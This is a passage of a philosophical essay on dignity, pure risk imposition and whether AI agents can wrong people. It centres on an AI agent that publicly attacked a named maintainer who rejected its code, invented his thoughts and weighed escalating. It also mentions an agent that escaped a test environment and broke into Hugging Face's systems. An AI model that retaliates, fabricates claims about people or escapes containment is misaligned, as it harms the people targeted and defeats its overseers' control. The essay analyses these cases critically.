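On this account, the injury is treating people as if they lacked this authority. Darwall thought that we hold one another to account as members of a moral community, so a bystander can recognise the injury as well as the target can. A target who feels no distress still has the authority and may decide not to use it. But nobody has a right to be admired, and a low opinion of someone's work is not a failure of recognition respect.

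### Indignity and offence

In *Dignity and Defamation*, his 2009 Holmes Lectures, Waldron defended hate speech laws as a way to protect people's dignity rather than to shield them from offence. He accepted that every person has an inherent worth that no law or social practice can take away. But he was mainly concerned with dignity as a social status, that of "a member of society in good standing", which lasts only if other people uphold it. A published claim that all Muslims are terrorists attacks that status. Waldron did not think the law should protect believers from the great distress that an attack on the Koran may cause, because such an attack leaves their standing as citizens intact.

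A person can also be hurt without losing standing with others. After Waldron published a short article on hate speech, a stranger emailed to call him a totalitarian and human excrement. He admitted that this left him "a little bruised", but a private message could hardly have lowered his standing with anyone else. Shambaugh's situation was roughly the reverse, since anyone could read the attack on him but it did not hurt him much.

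Waldron worried most about words that stay in view, like the "Christians only" signs that American Jews once campaigned against. According to a review of his later book, *The Harm in Hate Speech*, such messages deprive people of the assurance that they can count on just treatment in daily life. Finding out whether this has happened requires looking at the public environment and the messages about the group that everyone can see there. Waldron also thought an assault on dignity was bound to be distressing, and that no one could understand what was wrong with it while ignoring the distress. This fits most victims, but it doesn't make distress part of the definition. Double Aspect's *Offence and Defence* (2012) quotes Waldron's statement in the later book that hurt feelings more or less define offence but do not define indignity.

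Double Aspect, a Canadian legal blog, finds Waldron's distinction between attacking a belief and attacking the believer's standing helpful, but doubts that it can be maintained. Waldron allowed people to call a belief absurd as long as they did not attack the believer's standing. But the blog argues that calling a belief irrational suggests that the believer is an irrational person, who presumably shouldn't be trusted with public money. It also warns that speakers who are unsure where the line falls may keep quiet. That is a strong objection to a criminal law but a weaker one to the moral distinction, which the blog says people should try to observe.

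### The post about Shambaugh

The agent accused Shambaugh of insecurity and wrote out his supposed thoughts. In a passage quoted on The Shamblog, it announced what it thought had "actually happened" and then, in quotation marks, had him wonder what his value was if a machine could optimise code. Darwall's account fits best here. Shambaugh had the authority to close the proposal. A critic could have challenged the rule he was applying, but the agent treated his decision as a symptom of insecurity.

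Afterwards, in *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun listed its next steps as monitoring whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down", and considering an appeal to the matplotlib maintainers if the gatekeeping continued. An appeal would have acknowledged that the project was entitled to decide, but the agent left it as a later option after publicly attacking one of the maintainers.

The charge of prejudice is harder to classify. Waldron's main concern was with messages that members of a group are unworthy of equal citizenship, and nobody said that about Shambaugh. But Double Aspect quotes an example in which Waldron set a much lower threshold. He accepted calling the policies of Tea Party politicians dangerous, but thought that publishing a claim that the politicians were dishonest would attack their elementary dignity. By that standard, a claim that a maintainer decides out of prejudice would probably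 count too. The standard seems too strict, since some politicians are dishonest and some gatekeepers are prejudiced, and the public needs to be able to say so. The better complaint is that the agent based its charge on motives it had guessed and details it had invented.

Hellman's test, by contrast, suggests on balance that the post insulted Shambaugh without demeaning him. Calling someone prejudiced means that he has fallen short of a standard that applies to everyone, which does not rank him below other people. The agent's account also had little power over Shambaugh, since he could close its proposals but it could not close his. It gained some power by publishing where future employers might look, though it is a further question whether a machine can hold the kind of status Hellman had in mind. Margalit's theory suggests a similar result, because he was writing about institutions and because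 insecurity, which the post accused Shambaugh of, is a very human failing. On Hampton's theory, the answer depends on whether the post violated a claim Shambaugh had on others, such as a claim that they not publish falsehoods about him. In that case, the fabricated passages are the most likely to have injured him.

Shambaugh's name in the post's title matters most on Waldron's account. The agent could have expressed the same attitudes about "a maintainer", but few readers would have connected them with Shambaugh, and his standing would have been fairly safe. Because the title named him, the post became a lasting part of what strangers can find out about him.

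### Is dignity too vague to be useful?

Accounts of dignity differ enough to raise doubts about whether the word is worth keeping. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, 2025) argues that careless use of it does a disservice to the field. The European Union's AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it. Writers on care robots for the elderly have appealed to dignity both to defend the robots and to oppose them. In bioethics, critics called the concept a "conversation stopper" because people used it to rule out a technology without giving further reasons.

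Rueda and colleagues also pose a dilemma for critics who say AI threatens dignity. If dignity is the intrinsic worth of every human being, nothing can damage it, so it is unclear how AI could threaten it. If dignity is a status that depends on someone's role or behaviour, AI might damage it, but critics have to specify the damage. Rueda and colleagues would prefer critics to name the more concrete values they usually have in mind, such as equality, autonomy or the avoidance of undue harm.

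They themselves mention that people who complain about violated dignity probably mean that someone was treated *as if* they had none, which offers a way out of the first half of the dilemma. Hampton's account develops this thought by locating the injury in the acknowledgement of the person's worth, while the worth itself stays intact.

The concrete terms that Rueda and colleagues prefer cover much of the complaint against the agent, such as its made-up claims and its use of personal information. Those terms have a harder time explaining why Shambaugh would have a complaint if nobody had believed the post. "Undue harm" can't explain it, because there might have been none. The idea of standing offers an explanation, even if one prefers to avoid the word "dignity".

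Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025), in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*, reply that it is not hard to be precise about dignity. They ask writers to state which type of dignity they mean, and whether they mean the actor's efforts to show respect or the target's experience of it. These can differ. For example, a firm may copy features that customers in one market found respectful into another market, where customers take them as a sign of inattention. They also deny that autonomy or equality can stand in for dignity. They compare dignity to socio-economic status, since income contributes to that status but is not the same thing.

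The case of a resilient target requires separating conduct from experience, but the measures that Lamberton and colleagues recommend mostly record experience. One measure they cite is a five-item survey of *felt* respect for dignity, and Shambaugh's answers would presumably have shown little injury. Such surveys may be useful to a company designing a product, but they cannot detect a dignitary harm that the person does not feel.

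A third response is to do without a definition. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026), in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, argue that people can analyse practical cases as long as they agree steadily enough on the relevant examples. For their own analysis of therapy by AI, they borrow three strands of dignity from the philosopher Suzy Killmister:

- **Personal dignity** depends on living up to norms that a person sets for themselves.
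- **Social dignity** depends on living up to the norms of a community, and others violate it by making someone appear debased in the community's eyes.
- **Status dignity** depends on belonging to a group whose members are entitled to certain treatment, such as patients, who are entitled to confidentiality.

In Killmister's example, someone shares naked pictures of a person who has a cognitive impairment and does not care about the pictures. Sharing them still violates that person's social dignity, because they show the person breaking the community's norms.

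In the Shambaugh case, the agent did not make him break any norm of his own, so his personal dignity was safe. The charge of prejudice threatened his social dignity, because open-source programmers look down on maintainers who reject good work for bad reasons. Whether the charge injured his status dignity depends on what treatment a volunteer maintainer is entitled to, which people disagree about. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren's method works well for the leaking of therapy records, which almost everyone considers an indignity, but it helps less with an attack that a sizeable minority of online commenters thought Shambaugh deserved. Lukes's question to Margalit about who decides when interpretations conflict applies here too.

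### Disrespect that leaves nobody worse off

Critics can also accept that dignity is clear enough but deny that an affront to it is wrong apart from the harm it causes. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it leaves people worse off. If he is right about discrimination, the standard example of an affront to dignity, it would be surprising for a mere insult to wrong someone without harming them.

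In *Harmless Discrimination*, Slavny and Parr (2015) respond with cases designed to remove the harm. In one, Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, rejects dark-skinned applicants because she does not want to be around them. She believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she uses her connections to get each of them an extra place at Oxford, which they like just as much. She hides what she is doing so well that it does not encourage anyone else's racism. Slavny and Parr think she still wrongs the applicants.

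One could reply that Helen harms them by taking away a place at Cambridge, and then compensates them. Slavny and Parr therefore offer a case in which the victim loses nothing. A firm's staff are voting on a job applicant, and one votes against her because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her. His vote changes nothing, yet it seems to wrong her. A post that attacks someone but convinces nobody is similar.

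A defender of Lippert-Rasmussen could say that an affront to dignity is *itself* a harm, which the victim need not feel or even know about. Slavny and Parr accept for the sake of argument that there are harms of this kind. They imagine a philosopher who loses interest in her life's work, a brilliant manuscript, which a colleague then secretly destroys. Perhaps this harms her, even though she never learns of it and would not mind if she did. But they think treating every affront as a harm would make the harm-based account trivial, because any objectionable attitude would then count as a harmful consequence.

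If they are right, "dignitary harm" is strictly a misnomer, at least in cases like the pointless vote, because the person is wronged without suffering a setback. Someone who thinks people have an interest in others acknowledging their worth can keep the name. Either way, the applicant has a complaint that does not depend on her feelings.

The other objection is that the voter has a bad character but does nothing impermissible. Slavny and Parr reply with the case of a woman whose family will be killed unless she robs a post office. She robs it only for the thrill, and they think she acts wrongly even though she had a good reason to do it. Many philosophers would say instead that she did a permissible thing for a contemptible reason. T. M. Scanlon, for example, thinks that intentions do not generally determine whether an act is permissible, but he allows that there may be an exception when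 someone withholds a benefit because they regard a racial group as inferior.

Slavny and Parr trace the wrong to the discriminator's reasons, while Hampton and Hellman trace it to what the act means in public. The difference matters for the attack on Shambaugh because anyone can read the post and judge its meaning, but the reasons behind it are harder to establish. The operator denies having ordered the attack, and people disagree about whether software can act for reasons or feel contempt.

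Slavny and Parr also note that a hostile vote might wrong the applicant by exposing her to a risk of losing the job. They rule this out by stipulating that the voter knows his vote will make no difference. An operator who lets an AI agent publish freely about real people cannot know that what it publishes will make no difference.

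## Is it wrong to expose someone to a risk that never comes true?

The harm that an agent's post might cause often never happens. Shambaugh worried that the attack might one day lose him a job, but as far as he has said, it has not. Philosophers use the term "pure risk imposition" for exposing someone to a chance of harm that never comes about.

In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) describes a woman whose housemate points a revolver at her while she sleeps and plays one round of Russian roulette. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate never plays again. Almost everyone thinks that what the housemate did matters morally, but explaining why is surprisingly hard.

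If the sleeper found out, she might be terrified, buy a lock or move out. Bowen sets these effects aside because they might never happen. If the wrong lay in her anxiety, she would have no complaint while she slept, or if she later heard the story and laughed. Some philosophers exclude fear by definition. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, counts a risk as pure only if the person exposed to it does not know about it. A resilient target may know about the risk, but if she does not fear it, fear cannot explain her complaint any more than it explains the sleeper's.

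The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari argued in 2021 that risk harms people only contingently, through effects such as distress. On her view, harm can explain why imposing some risks is wrong, but not why it is wrong in general to impose a pure risk, meaning one that never comes true. If she is right, a person who stays calm and is unhurt has not been harmed by the risk, so any complaint they have must rest on something else.

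### A 3% chance of losing a job

Suppose Marcus runs an AI agent that publishes articles about local building projects without his checking them. The agent falsely accuses Leila, a surveyor, of taking money to approve an unsafe wall. On the evidence available to Marcus, there is a 3% chance that her employer will see the accusation and dismiss her, which would cost her £40,000 in lost pay. The employer never sees it, the website's host takes the page down after a month, and Leila keeps her job. A friend later tells her about the accusation, and it doesn't upset her.

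A false accusation may wrong Leila whatever the odds, because it misrepresents her. The question here is whether the 3% chance of loss gives her a further complaint. Multiplying that chance by the loss gives an expected loss of £1,200, which is one way to measure how bad the gamble was for her, even though she lost nothing.

### Is the risk itself a harm?

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein thinks it is. In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), she argued that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. Other things being equal, we prefer not to face a chance of harm, and thwarting that preference leaves us worse off. By this reasoning, the post harmed Leila as soon as it created the risk. She kept her job, but she still spent a month exposed to a risk she would have preferred to avoid. She may have had that preference even though she shrugged, since people can prefer to avoid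 something without getting upset about it. She would be unharmed only if she truly did not care whether she faced the risk.

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who denies that risk is a harm, objected that people can prefer almost anything, including a risky situation to a safe one. Bowen replies that this follows if a person's good depends on their own desires. One could instead consider what Leila would want if she knew all the facts, but then she would know that she was going to keep her job and would have no reason to mind the risk. Bowen answers that someone can know everything relevant to the odds without knowing the outcome.

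Bowen has a different objection to Finkelstein. Suppose Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can ski. If it snows but he never goes, the snow does him no good. Leila likewise wants to avoid a risk of dismissal because she wants to avoid dismissal. She was not dismissed, so on Bowen's view the risk did her no harm. Bowen allows that some people may dislike risk for its own sake, but the housemate's game matters morally whether or not the sleeper is one of them. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, calls Finkelstein's approach widely unpopular but argues that it survives the main objections.

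John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, connects risk with autonomy instead. *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) argues that imposing a risk affects a "nonmaterial" interest, one that a person can lose without any effect on their body, property or peace of mind. Following Joseph Raz, Oberdiek thinks people need a range of worthwhile options to run their own lives. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody goes that way.

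If Leila had applied for a better job while the post was online, the new employer would probably have searched for her name, so applying was less safe than she thought. She didn't apply and never noticed the difference, but on Oberdiek's account she had fewer good options that month. Kenneth Simons, reviewing Oberdiek's later book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, finds support in an example from John Locke. A man willingly stays in a room because he is enjoying the conversation, unaware that the door is locked and he couldn't leave if he tried.

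Oberdiek's account works less well for the sleeping woman, because it is hard to name an option the housemate took from her. Simons gives the similar case of a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient chooses to do will make that more likely. Simons also compares two threats to a man who plans to sit in his chair for a while. One is a gun that will kill him only if he sits still, and the other is a device that will kill him only if he moves. The device closes off far more options, but the gun is clearly the more serious threat.

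According to another review on Jotwell, the victim's options are the same as before once the revolver has failed to fire, so it is unclear what remains of the loss. A defender can answer that a temporary loss is still a loss, and Leila did have fewer safe options for a month. But Bowen adds that babies and people in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease lack the relevant kind of autonomy, and playing roulette with them is plainly no less serious. Oberdiek concedes in a note that some risks leave a person's autonomy intact, such as a trap in a remote forest that a city dweller will never visit. Lost options probably explain part of what is wrong with some risks, including Leila's, but they can't explain what is wrong in every case.

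Adriana Placani proposes a third interest, in dignity. She argues that deliberately imposing a risk of harm on someone without their consent treats them as having less moral worth, and that this treatment is itself a harm. Bowen thinks she has the explanation backwards. In Bowen's view, imposing the risk is disrespectful because we already owe it to people not to impose it, so the disrespect cannot be what makes the risk matter.

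### Counting the same loss twice

Bowen's most general objection applies to every view on which risk is a harm. Suppose the agent publishes the same accusation about Owen, another surveyor. His employer is stricter, so he faces a 30% chance of losing £40,000. If the harm of a risk equals the expected loss, Leila suffers a harm of £1,200 and Owen one of £12,000, even if both keep their jobs, which is believable so far.

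Now suppose they both lose their jobs. Adding the harm of the risk to the lost pay gives £41,200 for Leila and £52,000 for Owen, although each has lost the same thing. Bowen finds this implausible, and even more so for natural events. If lightning injures two people equally, nobody thinks it harmed one more because that person had been more likely to be struck.

Finkelstein's solution is that the actual loss absorbs the harm of the risk, so Leila and Owen would each suffer £40,000 of harm if dismissed. But they would still suffer the harm of the risk if they kept their jobs, so dismissal would leave Leila only £38,800 worse off and Owen only £28,000 worse off. The same job would be worth less to Owen just because he had been more likely to lose it. Bowen can't find a good reason why the harm of a risk should exist only when the risk fails to come true.

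The risks may still matter. Bowen says explicitly that exposing someone to a greater risk may *wrong* them more, even if the harm is the same, so Marcus could owe Owen a bigger apology than he owes Leila.

### What does "a 3% chance" mean?

The 3% figure used so far could mean at least two things. An evidence-relative probability is what a reasonable person would estimate from the evidence available at the time. An objective probability is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone believes, and writers on risk usually treat it as a frequency, such as the share of similar cases that end in dismissal.

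The evidence-relative chance of a harm can differ from the objective chance. Suppose that, because of a fault Marcus could not have known about, nobody outside the host's offices could open the page. The evidence-relative chance that Leila would lose her job was still 3%, but the objective chance was zero. Or suppose her employer had secretly bought software that finds online accusations against staff, and dismissed nine out of ten people it flagged. The software flagged Leila, but she kept her job. Her evidence-relative chance of dismissal was still 3%, but the objective chance was about 90%. Marcus imposed the same evidence-relative risk in both cases, even though the objective risks were very different.

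Rowe argues that risk is not a harm on either understanding. In one of his examples, Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, who is enjoying the weather. She reasonably believes that it holds one live bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. The one-in-six chance of killing him exists only in her estimate, which cannot set back his interests. Similarly, the 3% chance from a page that nobody could open describes what Marcus had reason to believe, but the page never put Leila's job in danger.

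Rowe tests objective risk by imagining a lottery machine with twenty balls that will fire a gun at Adam if it draws number 13. He asks when the risk begins to harm Adam. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and the outcome is fixed once a ball is drawn, so the harm would have to occur while the balls are tumbling. But suppose a perfect predictor can tell from all the earlier causes that number 13 will not come up. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew this would pay nothing to stop the machine. If the risk were itself a harm, the guardian would have a reason to pay.

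Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that we can define objective risk as the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows everything that can be known about the relevant facts. If perfect prediction is possible, the ideal reasoner will give number 13 no chance. Adam is then not at risk, so Rowe has not produced a case of harmless risk. If perfect prediction isn't possible, the guardian may have good reason to pay. Stefánsson compares objective risk to temperature, which also depends on facts outside anyone's mind and can make it unsafe to go for a run.

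On this reply, risk could still be a harm, but Leila may not have been exposed to it. If an ideal reasoner could have foreseen that her employer would miss the post, she was never at risk in Stefánsson's sense.

Frequencies raise a further problem, because a person belongs to many groups at once and the frequency of harm differs between them. Perhaps 3% of people accused of misconduct online lose their jobs, but 12% of surveyors accused of bribery do, and only 0.5% of people accused on obscure websites. Leila belongs to all three groups. According to Simons, Oberdiek thinks we have a duty to describe the risks we impose in a way we could justify to others, which means choosing the gravest description. Marcus would then have to use the 12% figure. Simons objects that it is unclear how narrowly to define the group. The risks of coal mining should be those that miners face, rather than those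 of everyone in coal country, but it is unclear whether they should be the higher risks that inattentive miners face. Perry, too, held that science and ordinary facts cannot settle what risk one person imposed on another, because we must also decide what the person imposing it ought to have known.

The evidence-relative figure is the better guide to whether Marcus acted wrongly, since he could act only on evidence that he had or should have looked for. Likewise, Beth wrongs Adam even though her gun holds a blank. But whether the post harmed Leila depends on what it actually did to her, and Rowe's argument about that is hard to reject.

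### Complaints that don't depend on harm

Kumar's contractualism explains wronging by what people may legitimately expect of one another. Kumar applies it to a drunk driver who speeds past a pedestrian and misses her only by luck. The driver still wrongs her, because he risks her life without justification and she was entitled to expect drivers to keep that risk within acceptable limits. Similarly, Leila could expect Marcus not to let software accuse her of bribery without a check. He breached that expectation when the agent published the post, and her complaint doesn't depend on whether she kept her job or felt upset.

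A risk may also matter because of the power held by whoever imposes it. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will and with impunity. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. The paper discusses residents of Chandler, Arizona, who protested in 2018 against tests of self-driving cars on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." On this account, imposing a risk is dominating when it makes people's safety depend on the will of someone who does not have to answer to them, even if nobody gets hurt or suffers psychologically.

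Whether Marcus dominated Leila depends on how easily she could stop him, which the 3% figure doesn't measure. His power over her would be limited if she could find out who ran the agent and get the post taken down within an hour. But if he was anonymous and could use the agent against her again the next day, she would have a serious complaint even though she kept her job. Shambaugh's situation was closer to the second case, since he didn't know who the operator was.

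Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination does not explain every wrongful risk. For example, domination seems the wrong way to describe playing Russian roulette with a sleeping pet. They suggest that risks can be wrong for different reasons.

Rights offer a broader explanation. Bowen suggests that people have a right that others not make it easy for them to be harmed, as well as a right against harm itself. He borrows an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson of two balls, one at the bottom of a hole and the other balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a slight breeze would have been enough to knock the second one off. In simplified form, Bowen's condition for a right of this kind has two parts:

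- The act would leave the person worse off in at least one situation close to the actual one.
- The person would be enough worse off there to give others a duty not to act in that way.

Leila meets both parts of Bowen's condition if her employer could easily have searched for her name. She might still meet them even if a fault hid the page from everyone, as long as the page could easily have worked. The condition therefore explains why luck does not clear Marcus of wrongdoing, without treating the risk as a harm.

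A simpler answer is that it was wrong to risk Leila's job because it would have been wrong to make her lose it. *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari, 2024) defends a view of this kind. The view fits how people normally talk, since most people would say that a game of Russian roulette was wrong because the player could have killed someone. It also explains why risking a graver harm is worse. Getting Leila dismissed with a false accusation would have wronged her however calmly she took it, so her calm does not excuse the risk either.

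The main answers differ about Leila as follows:

| Why the risk matters | While the post is online | After she keeps her job | Does her calm matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes distress | No harm, since she feels none | No harm | Yes, it removes the complaint |
| It frustrates a preference | The risk harms her | She has still suffered that harm | Only if she did not mind facing the risk |
| It closes off safe options | The risk harms her if it makes some choice unsafe | Her options return, but she lacked them for a month | No |
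| It breaches a legitimate expectation | Marcus wrongs her | He has still wronged her | No |
| It puts her in someone's power | Marcus wrongs her if he can do it at will and with impunity | Her complaint lasts as long as his power does | No |
| It makes harm too easy | Marcus violates her right | He has still violated it | No |

### Almost everything carries some risk

If imposing a risk can wrong a person who is never hurt, we may be wronging people all the time. Driving to work could kill a cyclist, and a game of frisbee could injure a passer-by. An AI agent that only reports football scores could confuse two players and damage someone's reputation. The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised this problem for anyone who accepts a strict prohibition on harming people. Such a prohibition must also cover some acts that merely risk harm, but if it covers all of them, hardly anything is permissible.

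A quick reply is that imposing everyday risks is only a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it needs a justification but often has one. Maheshwari and Nyholm say this about driving and frisbee, whose benefits usually outweigh the objection to the risk. But this reply doesn't settle what counts as a good enough justification.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to keep a right against risk. One is to set a threshold, so that only risks above a certain level violate the right. If the threshold were one in a thousand, a 3% risk would be thirty times too high. But any exact figure looks arbitrary, and people could get around it by dividing up the danger. An agent might publish forty posts about Leila, each with a 0.09% chance of costing her the job. Every post would be under the threshold, but if the chances were independent, the total would be about 3.5%.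 A threshold would have to apply to everything an operator exposes her to, not to each post separately. (Adding up risks to different people is a further problem.)

The other way is to accept that even ordinary activities infringe rights, and to require compensation instead of forbidding them. The philosopher David McCarthy has suggested that our liability practices reflect a norm of holding people liable for imposing risks, and Handfield and Pisciotta defend his idea against critics in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* Marcus might then owe Leila £1,200, though she lost nothing. But paying her wouldn't address the objection about power, since he could treat the money as the price of doing it again.

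Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, thinks that the puzzles about a right against having risks imposed on us become easier once we distinguish two ways of understanding how risky an act is.

Ordinary driving seems fair because it is reciprocal: drivers expose one another to similar dangers and share the benefits of the roads. The legal theorist George Fletcher built a theory of accident law on the difference between reciprocal and nonreciprocal risks, which Hurd (2003) both praises and criticises in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson similarly thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Leila has no agent that writes about Marcus, and she gains nothing from his agent, so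 neither idea excuses him. However, reciprocity is not enough by itself. Two drunk drivers who speed towards each other impose equal risks, and Maheshwari and Nyholm think that each dominates the other.

The most promising test is whether the person who imposes a risk could justify it to each individual exposed to it. As Simons explains, Oberdiek considers a risk permissible if nobody could reasonably reject the principle that allows it, given how that principle would benefit and burden them. Oberdiek argues that even an Amish farmer who rejects modern transport could not reasonably reject a principle that covers driving and every other activity with similar risks and benefits, because the farmer does other things that are just as risky to other people. Simons worries that such a broad principle may make a risk's permissibility depend on society's total benefit, which Oberdiek wanted to avoid.

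This test makes the 3% figure less important in Leila's case than it first appeared. She benefits from reporting on unsafe buildings, and even careful reporters make mistakes. She could hardly reject a principle that lets people publish well-supported accusations, even if it left her with a 3% chance of losing her job to an honest error. But she could reasonably reject one that lets Marcus's agent accuse people by name when Marcus could have checked the claim in five minutes. Her grounds for rejecting it would be the same if the chance had been 1%.

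## Can an AI agent wrong anyone, or only the people behind it?

Leila, the surveyor whom an AI agent falsely accused of bribery, has a complaint against Marcus, who let the agent publish without checking. It is less clear whether she also has one against the agent. Wronging someone means breaching a duty, so only something that can have duties can do it. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) gives the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts with a purpose, but it doesn't deserve blame, because moral requirements don't apply to bears. If they don't apply to AI agents either, then either somebody behind MJ Rathbun wronged Shambaugh or nobody did.

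### What does it take to have duties?

Philosophers call something a moral agent if it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. An AI agent may or may not be a moral agent.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that only something that can feel pleasure and pain can be a moral agent. Her zombies are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps off, but Véliz doubts that it did so for the reason she gave, since it has never felt pain. On Véliz's view, a system that feels nothing also values nothing, even if it has a list of "values" with a number attached to each, and so it cannot act for moral reasons.

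Darwall argues that a person's authority to make a demand is a reason in itself, apart from her pain, which makes Véliz's argument less convincing. If some moral reasons do not depend on pain, a creature that has never felt pain might still be able to grasp them. Most complaints from people who feel no distress rest on reasons of this kind. Véliz could answer that a creature with no feelings would not care about anyone's authority either, so it would have no motive to respect it.

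Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, denies that moral agency requires feeling. Semler holds that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why acts are wrong. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can, for example, follow another person's explanation, put it in their own words and apply it to a similar case. Semler argues that none of these abilities requires conscious experience. A man who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters that someone else is a refugee.

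Véliz's position allows for that case, because it requires only some acquaintance with pain, not with every kind of suffering. Semler replies that it is hard to see what this minimal acquaintance adds for someone who already knows that pain is bad, how it affects people and why they avoid it. But Semler admits that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative. It mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who think consciousness is necessary. Semler also says simple chatbots are not moral agents.

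List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares AI systems with corporations, whose behaviour economists explain by treating them as having aims of their own. List argues that if we cannot make sense of something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one. An agent in this modest sense has goals, has some representation of the world, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. MJ Rathbun plausibly qualifies, since it looked up Shambaugh's record and used what it found to pressure him.

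Moral agency requires more than this, but List tentatively thinks that AI systems, like corporations, could achieve it under certain conditions. But a corporation has conscious people in it, which, as Semler mentions, weakens the comparison. Those people can be ashamed of what the firm did, change its rules and pay its debts. MJ Rathbun had no members who could do any of this for it.

A more recent argument against machine responsibility concerns commitment. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holds that responsible agents recognise their actions as their own and can stand by them or disown them. People can do this when they deliberately deceive a friend, but not when they knock over a vase during an epileptic seizure. A language model calculates how probable each next word is and selects one, often with some randomness. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice, even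 in newer models that write out reasoning before they answer. On this view, responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use the models.

### Do these arguments fit recent agents?

Some of the claims behind these conclusions fit older software better than they fit MJ Rathbun. Véliz wrote that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. People now direct agents in ordinary English, and the operator's only reported correction after the attack was "you should act more professional".

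Formosa and colleagues conclude that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because language models respond mechanically to prompts and do not learn from experience as it happens. By their standard, even a bacterium is more of an agent, since it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. But MJ Rathbun managed its own reminders to check for mentions and look for new projects. Its personality file contained instructions to read and update the files that served as its memory from one session to the next. Updating its memory this way is a kind of learning, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

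Keshet's account of training is also out of date. Keshet writes that models learn to predict the next word of existing text and do not sample their own output until training is over. Developers now add a reinforcement learning stage, in which a model produces its own attempts and is trained to produce more like the ones that scored well.

These developments weaken the claim that AI systems only react, but they do not show that an agent cares about anything or endorses what it publishes. Formosa and colleagues compare current systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values come from outside and who never get the chance to question them. They leave open whether future systems could be limited moral agents without being conscious.

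The agent's apology is some evidence for the sceptics. A person who had come to see the post as wrong would normally take it down, but MJ Rathbun apologised and left it online. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can produce answers from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding a stable one, and an attack soon followed by an apology is consistent with this. The evidence is weak, though, since people also apologise without putting things right. Nobody has tested MJ Rathbun for the abilities on Semler's list. For now, it is most reasonable to assume that the agent had no duties to Shambaugh, but with less confidence than for the software of 2021.

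### Trespass, insult and risk

If AI agents have no duties, the consequences differ from one kind of wrong to another.

Trespass does not seem to require any particular attitude. A hiker who mistakes a private field for a public one trespasses without meaning any disrespect. But a bear that crosses the same field does not wrong the farmer, even if it does more damage, because the bear, unlike the hiker, has no duty to stay out. So whether an AI agent can trespass depends on whether it can have that duty, not on whether it bears anyone ill will.

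*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent entered systems that Hugging Face was entitled to keep closed, whatever the agent's mental states, if any. If the agent had no duty to stay out, any wrong lies in what OpenAI's staff did or failed to do to contain it. Tom's case is simpler because he ordered the search of Priya's messages. He used the agent to intrude on her, much as he might have used a hidden camera.

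It is harder to say whether an agent can insult someone. Slavny and Parr traced the wrong of discrimination to the discriminator's reasons. If insults work the same way, the post insulted Shambaugh only if someone felt contempt for him. Véliz says that algorithms feel neither ill will nor contempt, so a person would have to have meant the insult. If public meaning is what counts, as Hampton and Hellman thought, the writer's feelings matter less, and anyone who reads English can understand a post that calls a named man insecure and prejudiced. But readers who know that software wrote the post may take it differently.

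van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, build on Darwall's theory and argue that chatbots lack the capacities needed for respect between persons. Respect of this kind is mutual. To make a demand of someone is to assume that they can understand it and recognise your authority to make it, and a chatbot can do neither. Their own conclusion is about users: people who treat a chatbot as an equal fail to respect themselves. It would follow that Shambaugh had no reason to demand an apology from MJ Rathbun, and perhaps that he would have demeaned himself a little by doing so.

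For van der Rijt and colleagues, to offend someone's dignity is to deny, often implicitly, that the person is a full member of the moral community. If chatbots cannot recognise that status, it is hard to see how they could deny it. Yet one of the paper's examples is a helpdesk chatbot that responds to a request for a human by asking why the customer won't try talking to it first. On one reading, they say, the chatbot claims a standing it does not have. The customer may well feel slighted, but the obvious culprit is the company, which chose to make customers justify themselves to a machine.

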